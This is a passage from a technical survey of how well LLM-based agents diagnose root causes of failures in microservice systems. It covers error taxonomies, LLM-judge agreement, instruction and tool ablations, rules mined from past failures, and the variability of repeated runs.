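With the stronger model, ThinkDepth.ai found the right service much more often, but its maps were no better. When the fault passed through about five services before reaching the alarm, Qwen's accuracy dropped to 57.1%, while Sonnet's stayed at 85.7%.

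A link F1 of 0.67 can still reflect a sound explanation, because the true map includes every branch along which the fault spread. If the map has four links and the agent reports one complete path of two correct links, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67. An engineer needs one sound path to the alarm, but link F1 does not distinguish a missing side branch from a gap in the path itself. mABC's 0.15 is too low for missing side branches to explain, so its reasoning probably gave little support to many of its correct answers.

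Agents took up to 11 more rounds of queries to reach wrong answers than right ones, and in the runs that ended in wrong answers they more often strayed to services that the fault had not touched. In one such run, the agent reached the faulty service between steps 37 and 40 but never opened its metrics, then went back to the symptom and blamed the affected service. In another, from a different system, a disk fault in a storage node slowed the services that depended on it, and the agent blamed an advertising service that was always noisy.

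Two of the researchers sorted all 154 failed runs of ThinkDepth.ai by type of error. Qwen typically failed to check the data. In 63.5% of its failures, it never checked the resource use or restarts of a specific component, compared with 34.0% of Sonnet's failures. Sonnet usually checked the data but misread it. It misinterpreted telemetry in 86.0% of its failures, for example by confusing the service that made a call with the one that received it, and in 82.0% it claimed a cause outside the list it was supposed to choose from. An engineer could notice that an agent never opened a metric, but a misreading of the right metric is harder to notice because the report contains the evidence.

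Flawed reasoning can still lead to a right answer. In a later test on 57 failures from another system, Lu and colleagues found an average of 3.29 kinds of flaw in runs that gave a wrong answer and 0.71 in runs that gave a right one.

### Sixteen reasoning failures

The agents in that study wrote their own database queries, so some failures could have come from bad queries. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, removed most of that work to see how well the models reasoned. Ordinary programs turned the telemetry into alerts before passing it to the models. They used Drain on the logs, keeping the errors and the rare templates, and flagged metric values more than three standard deviations from the mean. The models also had access to a map of which services called each other and which machines they ran on.

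The test used 152 faults from MicroSS, a small application, and 148 from OpenRCA's market data, which has more components and three times as many fault types. Riddell and colleagues ran six open models, with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, in three workflows. In the first, the model received everything in one prompt. In the second, known as ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and calling tools that read the map and the alerts. In the third, it wrote a plan and then carried it out. One model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, could not call tools, so it ran only in the first workflow. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

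Each answer contained three ranked hypotheses. The table shows how often at least one of them had both the right component and the right fault type.

| Model | MicroSS, one prompt | MicroSS, ReAct | MicroSS, plan first | Market, one prompt | Market, ReAct | Market, plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.074 | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
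| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Random guess | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Working in steps helped little or not at all, and it made the smallest model much worse, as that model often ran into errors or the step limit. The researchers chose open models because companies may want to keep their telemetry in-house. Much stronger models exist in late 2026, so these results are a poor guide to a current system's accuracy.

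Llama 3.3 did best at describing how the fault could have spread. With ReAct, at least one of its three paths was valid in 73% of the market cases, but it found the right component and fault type in under 2%. A path counted as valid if all its links existed in the map, whether or not the fault had travelled along them. The model could evidently find a possible route for a wrong cause almost as easily as for a right one, so a plausible route does not confirm the diagnosis.

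Riddell and colleagues then withheld one kind of alert at a time. Without metrics, the models typically found the right component 7 to 15 points less often. Without logs, they were up to 13 points worse at naming the fault type, presumably because an error message often describes what went wrong. Removing the traces usually helped, raising the share of valid paths by up to 28 points and the share of fully correct hypotheses by up to about 7. Trace alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models tended to follow the calls between services and overlook other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. This result applies to alerts made by one simple detector, and a better summary of the traces might not distract the models.

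The researchers read sample runs to classify the mistakes and refined their list of mistake types over seven rounds, ending with sixteen. In these rounds, a person and a language model labelled the same runs.

| Group | Reasoning failures |
|---|---|
| General | invented evidence; causes placed after their effects; causal links without support; evidence too weak for the claim; anchoring (fixing early on one hypothesis); invalid inference; self-contradiction |
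| Specific to diagnosis | misread metrics; blaming the component that shows the symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence against that copy; arbitrary choice of evidence |
| Procedural | keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; treating imagined tool results as real; endless speculation; repetition without progress; arithmetic errors |

GPT-5 then acted as an LLM judge, a language model that grades the output of another, and marked these failures in 3,073 runs, finding about five per run. Anchoring, repetition without progress, arbitrary choice of evidence, and keeping a contradicted belief were the clearest signs of a wrong answer. Runs with any one of these four were right less often than runs without it, by at least 15 percentage points and at least 45% in relative terms.

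These are correlations, and a hard case can cause both repetition and a wrong answer, so a prompt that stops the repetition might not improve the diagnosis. Two of the failures, weak evidence and blaming the component that shows the symptom, were even associated with more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring. Every run had to contain three hypotheses, and it counted as correct if any of them was correct and as flawed if any was flawed. A model that was confident in its first hypothesis often had to add a less plausible second and third.

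### Twelve pitfalls on OpenRCA

In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent, OpenRCA's own, with five different models on all 335 cases, a total of 1,675 runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro fully solved the most cases (12.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 the fewest (3.9%).

They sorted the problems into twelve types, which they call pitfalls. Seven concern a single model's reasoning and code, and the table shows the share of runs with each.

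| Pitfall | All runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave data a meaning it does not have | 71.2% | 66.9% | 79.5% |
| Skipped relevant metrics or components | 63.9% | 68.4% | 73.5% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 40.0% | 34.2% |
| Wrote code that failed | 27.2% | 1.8% | 65.5% |
| Relied on one kind of telemetry | 26.9% | 35.5% | 39.3% |
| Analysed the wrong time window | 23.3% | 14.3% | 33.9% |
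| Did not check a finding against other sources | 18.6% | 11.9% | 35.4% |

Three more pitfalls arise between the controller and the model that writes the programs. The most common was code that did not do what the controller had asked, which occurred in about a quarter of the steps counted for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The controller could also repeat an instruction that had already failed, or misunderstand what a result represented. In the last two pitfalls, the agent ran out of memory or steps.

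Failed code nearly disappeared with the best model, and so did misunderstandings between the two roles. But every model still misinterpreted data in at least 66% of its runs and skipped relevant evidence in at least 53%. Kim and colleagues conclude that these failures come from the agent's design, because all five models shared it.

That is only partly convincing, because the models also shared the task, and such errors might be common in any agent that fails nearly nine times in ten. GPT-5.2 later solved 22.1% of the same cases with the same agent, so the model also matters. The 57-failure test by Lu and colleagues gives the conclusion some independent support. In wrong runs, each kind of flaw occurred at more similar rates when two models ran in the same agent than when the agents differed.

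Kim and colleagues also tried to reduce the pitfalls. They first wrote two new versions of the controller's instructions for Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on 70 bank cases. One required an explicit hypothesis for each category of metric, and the other described the common pitfalls and told the model to avoid them. Neither meaningfully improved the diagnoses. The first made the model look at metrics it had ignored before, but it misread them about as often. With the second, the model mentioned the pitfalls in its reasoning but still fell into them.

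Changing how the two roles communicate worked better. They had exchanged only short summaries. After the change, the controller also received the code and its full output, including error messages, and the programming model received the controller's analysis. Communication pitfalls fell by about 14 points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. Runs took 22% less time because the agent needed fewer steps.

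The effect on diagnosis is much less certain. Of 41 bank cases, GPT-5 mini solved none before the change and two after it, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from one to three, and Solar Pro 2 went from two to three. Gains this small could be due to chance. Gemini had solved 19.9% of all the bank cases in the main experiment but only 2.4% of these 41 before the change, so either the subset was unusually hard or the scores vary a lot between runs.

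### Checking the LLM judges

No one can read thousands of agent runs closely, so the last two studies used a language model as the first step in counting failures. The value of those counts depends on how well the model agrees with people.

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

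Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Lu and colleagues had two reviewers accept or reject each of their 500 causal maps. The reviewers accepted 96.8% and 96.6% of the maps and agreed on 97.4%, but they would have agreed on 93.6% by chance if they had accepted maps at random at those rates. Kappa is therefore (0.974 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936), or about 0.59, which is only moderate. When one reviewer rejected a map, the other often accepted it.

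Riddell and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.92 for their GPT-5 judge, based on two of the researchers independently reviewing 30 of the 3,073 runs, about 1%. The paper does not make clear whether the kappa measures the researchers' agreement with each other or with the judge. Agreement with each other would not show that they agreed with the judge. The judge had also already marked the runs they reviewed, and people who see a verdict first tend to accept it, so this kind of check usually gives higher agreement than labelling from scratch. The rarer failures can have come up only a few times in 30 runs.

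Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code, as their judge. It first looked for problems freely, and once they had settled on the twelve types, it answered a yes-or-no question about each. They write that they verified every classification, but they do not report how often they overruled the judge. Some of the questions, such as whether an agent mistook a symptom for the cause, can only be answered by someone who knows the true cause, and a reviewer who knows it can easily find fault with any other line of inquiry. Gopal and Krishnan's check of the market data had a similar problem, because they knew which component to look at.

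A judge may also favour its own output, so Riddell and colleagues chose one that was not among the models they tested. Kim and colleagues had one Claude model judge another, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of misinterpretation in their results.

Judges do worse when they have to say where a run went wrong. For *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each read 1,496 failed runs by agents on general tasks and named the step they thought had caused the failure. All three agreed on 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346. The other 384, about a quarter, needed manual review. All three judges can agree on a wrong answer, and the runs they agreed on were not manually reviewed.

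Together, these checks support the broad findings, for example that models often misread data and that anchoring is associated with wrong answers. They are not enough to compare two models whose rates differ by only a few points.

### What a written trace can show

Some parts of a reasoning trace, the record of a run, are more trustworthy than others. Software records the tool calls and their results, so these show reliably what the agent retrieved. If the shop's settings line appears in none of the results, the agent cannot have read it during the run, even if it reports that it did. The model writes the rest of the trace, which may not reflect how it arrived at the answer.

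*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a "trace-output gap", in which a model's written reasoning rejects a causal claim but its final answer accepts it. The paper proposes a judge that rejects an answer if the reasoning does not support it. This catches contradictions, but it cannot catch a consistent explanation that the model wrote to fit an answer it had reached in some other way.

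The agents of Lu and colleagues drew their causal maps after investigating, so they could include links they had never checked. In 54.0% of Sonnet's failed runs and 68.3% of Qwen's, the agent claimed that a fault had passed between two services without checking that link in the traces. A correct link could also come from memory, because Train Ticket's code is public and a model may know from training which of its services call each other.

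A model can also use evidence without mentioning it, so a short explanation does not prove that the answer was a guess.

To find out whether a diagnosis depends on a piece of evidence, researchers have to change the evidence and run the agent again. They could delete the settings line from the shop's logs, or edit it so that the limit stays at fifty. If the agent still attributes the fault to the connection limit with the same confidence, its diagnosis did not depend on the settings line, even if its first report quoted the line in full.

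## Experiments on evidence, instructions and tools in diagnosis

Deleting the settings line would show whether the shop's agent depends on it, but the agent can also fail for other reasons. If it wrongly names the database as the cause, it may never have retrieved the settings line, or it may have been instructed to stop at the first odd metric. The model may not have learned that five connections are too few for this shop's traffic. Or the agent may have had everything it needed and still chosen the database because both warnings mention it. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, a better search tool will not help an agent that already has the line.

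Three studies from July to October 2026 try to tell these causes apart. In all three, the agents usually had some sign of the true cause and then chose something else, though the studies define a sign differently.

### The same evidence with different instructions

OpenRCA's agent extracts evidence while it reasons, so changing its instructions also changes the evidence it works from. Gopal and Krishnan avoided this by extracting the evidence beforehand with ordinary programs. For each metric, a program set a threshold from that day's values, such as the 95th percentile, and kept only the readings that crossed it. GPT-5.2 then received the same abnormal readings, system description, list of possible answers and tools for reading logs and traces in every condition.

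The standard instructions had five steps. The model had to list every abnormal component, group the anomalies by component and time, work out a likely fault and start time for each group, select the root cause, and review its choice. In the selection step, it had to sort the candidates by start time and was not allowed to dismiss the earliest one as a side effect of another. In a second condition, a short instruction telling the model to use its own judgement replaced all five steps.

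OpenRCA's market system has two deployments, which run the same application and have the same kinds of fault. The table shows the results on one of them, which has 78 cases. The added rules describe how to recognise each fault.

| Instructions | Added rules | Cases fully solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | none | 11 | 14.1% |
| Five steps, without the preference for the earliest anomaly | none | 19 | 24.4% |
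| No fixed steps | none | 22 | 28.2% |
| Five steps | written without failure data | 15 | 19.2% |
| Five steps | written by hand from past failures | 19 | 24.4% |
| Five steps | mined from past failures | 28 | 35.9% |
| No fixed steps | mined from past failures | 33 | 42.3% |

Removing the five steps doubled the number of solved cases. On the other deployment, it raised the number from 12 to 19 of 70.

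Most of the harm seems to come from the preference for the earliest anomaly, which can mislead the agent when an earlier fault is still affecting the system. A cause comes before its effects, so in the shop the payments service logs its first warning three seconds before the other services log errors. But if the agent's data starts at 10:00, while the gateway is still recovering from a network fault at 9:50, the gateway has the earliest anomaly and the instruction leads the agent to favour it.

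The market data has the same problem, because a window can still contain the effects of the previous fault. With the full instructions, 53% of the predicted start times fell exactly on the edge of the window, where no injected fault began. When Gopal and Krishnan deleted only the instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly, that share fell to 15%, and the median error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34, within the 60 seconds that OpenRCA allows. The deletion fixed 11 cases and broke three.

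This is good evidence that the instruction caused the timing errors on this deployment, since nothing else changed. Leftover anomalies could plausibly have misled the model, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

Fixed procedures can also keep an agent from reading the evidence. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared published diagnosis agents with simpler set-ups that leave the investigation to the model, using 90 failures from eight public data sets. The simpler set-ups ranked a true cause first in 65% to 77% of cases, while the published agents did so in 16% to 53%.

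In one of these failures, a wrong setting cut off an inventory service, and the cart service's calls to it failed. Lines in the cart's logs reporting a refused connection rose from 43 before the fault to 609 during it. An agent called Flow-of-Action, which follows written procedures, chose a general procedure with no step for reading logs and blamed the cart. The test was somewhat unfair to this agent, which normally receives the type of fault with the alarm and uses it to pick a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would give away part of the answer.

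Published agents and simple set-ups differ in many ways besides their fixed steps, and Bi and colleagues suggest removing the fixed steps from a single agent as a more direct test. Gopal and Krishnan's experiment is close to that test and suggests the same conclusion.

### Rules learned from past failures

The mined rules helped more than any change to the instructions. To produce them, Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 the correct answers to the 70 failures on the other deployment. The model traced a chain of evidence from the extracted data to each answer, compared it with the reasoning in the diagnosis, whether that had succeeded or failed, and wrote rules that would have helped. Each rule had to cite a specific reading, log entry or trace. The model then merged 429 draft rules into 158.

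One of the mined rules covers a fault in which a container reads far too much from disk, which also overloads its processor. If disk reads jump from near zero to very large values, the model should name disk reading as the fault, even if the processor readings are abnormal too. On the test deployment, GPT-5.2 correctly named none of the six faults of this kind without rules and all six with the mined rules.

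As a control, the same model wrote rules from the names of the faults and metrics alone. These rules raised the number of solved cases only from 11 to 15, and 29% of their citations were to metrics that never appeared in the extracted data, compared with 1% for the mined rules. The useful content of the mined rules therefore probably came from the failures rather than the model's general knowledge.

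A case from 21 March 2022 shows how a rule can change a model's diagnosis without adding evidence. The shipping service was reading too much from disk. GPT-5.2 listed it as a candidate with the right start time and noted its very large reads, but rejected it because the checkout service's anomalies had begun earlier. The model had recorded the size of the checkout service's reads, about 16 MB, but not the size of the shipping service's, about 2,410 MB. On a second attempt, the prompt included the hand-written rules, one of which required sustained reads above 100 MB. The model compared the two figures and chose the shipping service. However, the researchers wrote those rules from failures on the same deployment, possibly including this one.

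Other work also finds that agents lack knowledge of the particular system. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a telecom case in which a general-purpose agent blamed a network-error counter because it showed the largest jump, although that counter was always noisy under load. The true cause was an overloaded processor in a container, where the change was smaller but the normal level was close to zero. Huang and colleagues built a layer around the agent that collects lessons from its successful and failed diagnoses and tests each one before adding it. Averaged over four models, this raised the share of correct first answers from 36.1% to 59.0%. In *TraceBench* (2026), which uses data from simulators, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 20 to 32 points of accuracy without background on the domain. When the prompt already included that background, labelled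 examples added cost but little accuracy.

Gopal and Krishnan's comparison does not completely separate knowledge from instructions. Of the 158 mined rules, 37 are about where to place the start time or how to choose between candidates, and seven contradict the preference for the earliest anomaly. Some of the gain came from undoing a bad instruction, since the mined rules added 17 solved cases when the five steps were in the prompt and 11 when they were not.

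The numbers are also small. Gopal and Krishnan made seven comparisons between sets of rules. If each of seven independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. They corrected for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect.)

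For fully solved cases, only the gains from the mined rules (p = 0.008) and from the hand-written rules on the telecom data (p = 0.044) stayed significant at the 0.05 level after the correction. However, the researchers had based the hand-written rules on about 24 of the 51 telecom failures. On 31 cases that they kept out of that work as far as their records allowed, the rules still raised the number solved from 7 to 16.

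The corrected p-value was 0.06 for the advantage of the mined rules over the control and 0.07 for the doubling after the five steps were removed. These effects may well be real, but the evidence for them is weaker than the percentages suggest. Every condition ran only once except the five steps without rules, which solved 11 cases on the first run and 12 on the second.

Rules can also cause new errors. The mined rules fixed 19 cases and broke two, while the hand-written rules for the bank fixed 22 and broke 10. Because the two market deployments are so alike, it is unclear how well mined rules would work on a different system. Using them on the system whose failures they came from would be safer.

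### Tools that do part of the diagnosis

A program can do more than extract evidence, and may even propose the root cause. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, tested how much of the work to give to tools. They built 24 tools at three levels:

- Data-access tools return readings, averages and the connections between services.
- Analysis tools look for anomalies, sudden changes and related metrics.
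- Diagnosis tools return a ranked list of suspects, calculated with older root-cause methods.

In a separate set-up, the agent had only Python instead of these tools, so it had to write its own analysis. Luo and colleagues used the 375 RCAEval failures that have only metrics, so the results do not directly show how agents handle logs. These failures cover five types of fault in three applications. The table gives results for Qwen3.7-Plus, the strongest of the four models, in seven of the eight set-ups.

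| Tools | Right service first | Right fault type | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python only | 85.4% | 41.4% | 89 s |
| Data access | 52.7% | 24.3% | 51 s |
| Analysis | 68.8% | 44.4% | 53 s |
| Diagnosis | 82.8% | 45.6% | 36 s |
| Data access and diagnosis | 83.6% | 47.6% | 40 s |
| Analysis and diagnosis | 78.2% | 48.6% | 40 s |
| All three | 78.0% | 49.0% | 49 s |

Adding the analysis tools to the diagnosis tools made the agent worse at finding the service. The diagnosis tools' top suspect was the same in nearly every case either way, so the drop came from what the agent did with it. With the diagnosis tools alone, the agent replaced a correct top suspect with a wrong one in 4.2% of runs and a wrong one with a correct one in 2.7%. With the analysis tools as well, these figures were 9.3% and 3.8%. In both set-ups, an agent that always accepted the top suspect would have been right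 about 84% of the time.

In one case, the researchers had delayed network traffic to the authentication service of Train Ticket, the booking system. The diagnosis tool ranked that service first, but an analysis tool gave its highest anomaly score to a memory metric in the payment service. The agent found nothing abnormal in the authentication service's memory or processor use, concluded that its slowness was a side effect, and identified the payment service as the cause.

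The analysis tools were much more reliable in some applications than in others. When the agent switched from the top suspect to the component that the tools ranked as most abnormal, it was right in 79% of cases on the web shop Online Boutique, but in only 5% on Sock Shop and Train Ticket. An engineer could not know in advance how reliable the tools would be on her system, so she would have to test them on its past failures.

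In the set-ups with analysis or diagnosis tools, Qwen3.7-Plus considered the true cause in at least 96% of runs. Among runs that named the wrong service, it had considered the right one in 84% to 95%. But a service counts as considered if its name merely appears in the agent's reasoning or in a request to a tool. Online Boutique has 12 services, so an agent that looks at most of them will nearly always meet this standard, whether or not it finds anything useful. The cases where the agent discarded a correct top suspect are stronger evidence of a bad final choice, because the agent had the right answer at the top of a list.

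The search for a cause still fails when the tools are poor and the system is large. In 30.1% of runs on Train Ticket, Qwen3.7-Plus with data-access tools alone never considered the true cause, compared with at most 2.4% on the two much smaller applications. Diagnosis tools cut the Train Ticket figure to 4.3%. The three weaker models, with Python alone, never considered the true cause in 41% to 51% of runs.

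*Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) also found that a large share of failures were search failures. It examined 100 failed diagnoses by a basic agent with tools for logs, metrics and traces. In 57, the agent stopped before it reached the true cause. In 35, it found signs of the cause but ranked something else higher, and in the other eight it dropped the cause from its answer.

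Naming the type of fault was harder than finding the faulty service. No set-up got more than 49% of the types right, compared with 20% for guessing. Many kinds of fault overload processors and slow replies, and the agent tended to name the fault after these symptoms. With Python alone, it labelled most memory and disk faults as processor faults, and in 46.2% of all runs it found the right service but gave the wrong type. At the shop, such an agent might report that the payments service is slow, which the engineer already knows.

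### Evidence cards

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, September 2026) is a system in which programs find the anomalies and a language model only interprets them. It is built around "evidence cards", each of which covers one abnormal component and one kind of resource, such as a container's memory, and gives the start time, the supporting metrics and the possible faults. The model reads the cards and can get more detail through a few fixed tools, but it cannot read the raw files or run code.

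One extraction step identifies the level at which a fault began. If several containers on the same server slow down together, the program makes a card for the server. If only one slows down, it makes a card for that container.

In a telecom case, the query covered 04:00 to 04:30, and the programs produced six cards. Two were for brief spikes in database connections between 04:01 and 04:03, and the others were for two slow containers and two busy servers. A measure of overall system health did not worsen until 04:19, so the model rejected the database spikes as too early. One container's processor use had risen at 04:19 while its neighbour on the same server stayed healthy, which ruled out a fault in the server. The model correctly named an overloaded processor in that container. An instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly would have favoured a database.

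EviRCA fully solved 43.9% of the 335 OpenRCA cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 40.6% with Qwen3.7-Plus. OpenRCA's own agent solved 13.1% and 13.4% with the same models and used 15 to 26 times as many tokens with DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues also removed parts of EviRCA one at a time, with DeepSeek as the model. On the telecom data, its score fell by 45.1 points without the traces and by 37.3 without the step that moves evidence from containers to servers. Many telecom faults began in a server but showed up only as slow containers, so EviRCA needed both the traces and this step to report them correctly. The largest drop on the bank data was 3.7 points, and no removal changed the score on the market data by more than about three.

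They also removed a short paragraph of expert guidance on each system. The score fell by 11.8 points on the telecom data and hardly changed on the other two datasets, which suggests that careful prompting does not explain most of the gain. But EviRCA still had a file describing each system, including which containers run on which server and which faults fit which resource. OpenRCA's own agent received neither the cards nor this file, so the large gap between the two reflects the added knowledge as well as the division of work.

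Wang and colleagues conclude that a model does not need to explore raw telemetry freely, but Bi and colleagues' results suggest that free exploration can help. In their tests, a model given a single prompt with evidence chosen by fixed rules ranked a true cause first in 65.3% of cases, compared with 72.8% for an agent that wrote its own database queries and 77.2% for the coding agent Codex. The single prompt is not a direct test of EviRCA, whose model can ask for more detail. Bi and colleagues left EviRCA out because it needs a hand-written file for each new system.

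### Comparing the three studies

In each study, most errors occurred when the evidence was already available, but the studies define "available" in different ways.

| Study | Failures examined | When the evidence counts as available | Share of errors with evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and Krishnan | 70 from OpenRCA's market data | A model that knows the answer can trace it in the extracted data | 92% of wrong answer parts |
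| Luo and colleagues | 375 from RCAEval, metrics only | The agent mentioned or queried the true service | 84% to 95% of runs that named the wrong service |
| Wang and colleagues | 335 from OpenRCA | The true component reached the evidence given to the model | 77.5% of failures with a single fault |

The first row comes from Gopal and Krishnan's audit of the five-step condition without rules. Counting the component, fault type and start time as separate parts of each answer, the model got 130 parts wrong across the 70 cases. The audit found a signal for the correct answer in 120 of these (92%). Two site reliability engineers independently judged a sample of 30, and their agreement with the audit (kappa of 0.70 and 0.92) was at least as good as with each other (0.63). However, the audit and the engineers' review were both done with the correct answers known, so the 92% is an upper bound.

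A model may choose the wrong cause because the evidence fits two causes equally well, or because it does not know, for example, that one counter is always noisy. None of the three measures can distinguish these errors from poor reasoning. Lu and colleagues sort failures more finely, into evidence that the agent never queried, evidence that it misread, and general reasoning errors, but a misreading can also come from not knowing the system.

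Wang and colleagues found that when at least one of their two models failed a case, both failed it 81% to 87% of the time. They take this as a sign that the cases the models still fail are ambiguous. But a wrong label would produce the same pattern, and so would a gap in the extracted evidence, which was the same for both models.

The scores cannot be compared. Qwen3.7-Plus got 82.8% with Luo and colleagues' diagnosis tools and 40.6% in EviRCA, but the first score required only naming the right service, while the second required getting every requested part of the answer right. Gopal and Krishnan's best result on market data, 42.3%, is higher than EviRCA's 29.7%, but it comes from a different model tested on one of the two deployments, using rules drawn from solved failures on the other deployment.

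Network faults were a weak point in all three studies. Luo and colleagues' agent almost never identified lost packets. In 89.6% of EviRCA's failed market cases with a network fault, the evidence did not include the faulty component. Gopal and Krishnan's test deployment had nine faults in which containers had to resend network packets, and GPT-5.2 named none of them correctly, with or without the rules.

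On the other deployment, they traced one such failure to the extraction, which used the same threshold for resent packets on every server. It flagged a server unrelated to the fault and missed the two that hosted the faulty service. The fixed extraction made their comparison fair, but it removed the evidence before the model started, so no instruction or rule could recover it.

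## Repeated runs, reworded prompts and altered logs

An agent can give a different diagnosis on a second run even if the evidence, instructions and model stay the same. Gopal and Krishnan ran GPT-5.2 at its least random setting and still caution that repeated runs may differ. The shop's engineer usually sees only one answer per incident, so she cannot tell whether the agent would give the same diagnosis tomorrow, or after a colleague rewords its instructions or a software update rewords the logs.

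### Why the same log gets different answers

A language model gives each possible next token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / (sum of e^(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Suppose the agent is about to name a service, and "payments" scores 2, "database" scores 1, and every other name scores far lower. At a temperature of 1, the agent names payments 73% of the time, and at 0.2 it does so 99% of the time. At zero, it always picks the name with the highest score.

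The scores can fluctuate between identical requests. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), this happens because providers process many customers' requests in one batch, where the other requests affect the arithmetic, and because successive requests may go to different graphics processors. If payments scores 1.50 and database 1.49, a small fluctuation can reverse their order even at a temperature of zero. In an agent, one changed word can lead to a different search, and all the later evidence may differ too. Some models do not let users choose a temperature, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 is one of them.

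A provider can also change the model behind an interface without changing the model's name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses statistical tests to distinguish such changes from ordinary fluctuation. An engineer could check more crudely by rerunning the same past incidents every week.

The prompt also affects the results. In tests by Li and colleagues, a plain instruction caught 50% of the faults in the BGL supercomputer log with a precision of 0.78. Adding examples raised recall to 87% but lowered precision to 0.55. F1 rose only from 0.61 to 0.67, so F1 alone doesn't show how differently the two prompts behave. Other changes of wording have smaller effects. Patel raised GPT-4's F1 on HDFS from 0.883 to 0.912 by adding context and clearer instructions, but did not report the variation between runs, so chance could account for part of the gain.

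Prompt examples that improve one model's parsing can worsen another's. In the parser comparison by Astekin and colleagues, four examples raised GPT-3.5's correct templates from 309 to 531 out of 1,354. The same examples cut the count for Zephyr, a small open model, from 126 to 63. Zephyr returned the template from the prompt in 364 cases and nothing in 56.

The small models that Patel and colleagues tested flagged nearly everything when given only an instruction, but with two fixed examples they sometimes flagged too little. On the HDFS and OpenStack logs they flagged as few as 1.6% of windows, although half were faulty. Two standard corrections for a model's general bias towards one label made little difference. Before correction, the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of windows in 11 of 24 combinations of model, log and prompt. This fell to 10 with one correction and rose to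 12 with the other. The bias seems to depend on the log as well as the model. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Claude Haiku 4.5, each run once without examples, both flagged too much on BGL and Thunderbird and too little on HDFS and OpenStack.

A model also has a maximum input length, its context window. RoBERTa, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, takes 512 tokens, enough for about twenty of the shop's log lines. Whether the settings line is among them depends on where the window starts. Patel attributes 68% of the errors that fine-tuned models made on HDFS to sequences that were too long.

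### Stable and unstable errors

Suppose the shop's agent investigates the incident ten times and wrongly blames the database every time. More runs do not help, and the agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable. If it instead blames payments six times and the database four times, the engineer can see from the disagreement that its answers are unreliable, and a majority vote correctly picks payments. She cannot tell from a single run which kind of error she has.

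Bi and colleagues ran two agents, Codex and one that wrote database queries, three times each on their 90 failures. With the cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, Codex ranked a true cause first in 62%, 69% and 76% of cases in its three runs, and the query-writing agent did so in 66% to 71%. The two agents solved 32% to 36% of the cases in some runs but not in others, and they never solved 14% to 16%.

With the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, Codex stayed between 86.7% and 87.8%, and the query-writing agent between 81.1% and 85.6%. The share of cases with mixed results fell to 7% or 8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only two to seven percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore came from reliably solving cases that the weaker model had solved only sometimes.

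Even with Sol, roughly one case in thirteen switched between right and wrong across Codex's three runs, although the overall scores were about one point apart. Three runs are also too few to prove that an error is stable. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a case will fail all three times with a probability of 0.8³, or 51%.

### Repeated runs in parsing and detection

*An Exploratory Study on How Non-Determinism in Large Language Models Affects Log Parsing* (Astekin, Hort and Moonen, 2024) tested six models by repeatedly giving them the same messages from the logs of 16 systems. Some models were more consistent than others, and a temperature of zero did not guarantee identical templates. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models ten times on eight general tasks, with settings that should have removed randomness. Accuracy still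 varied by up to 15% between runs.

In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), a language model answered each of a set of queries about security logs five times. Most queries got the same F1 every time, but about 5% scored 0 in some runs and 1 in others. The model was least consistent on an audit log when it had neither templates nor sample lines, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between runs in the typical query's F1.

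Some models do not always return a usable answer. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) asked three models to classify 75 login scenarios as normal or anomalous and to reply in a fixed format. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, always followed the format. GPT-OSS, an open model with 20 billion parameters, followed it in only 22 scenarios. In two repeat runs with nothing changed, it gave 29 valid answers each time. Across the three runs, 21, 26 and 25 of the valid answers were correct, so accuracy among valid answers was 95.5%, 89.7% and 86.2%.

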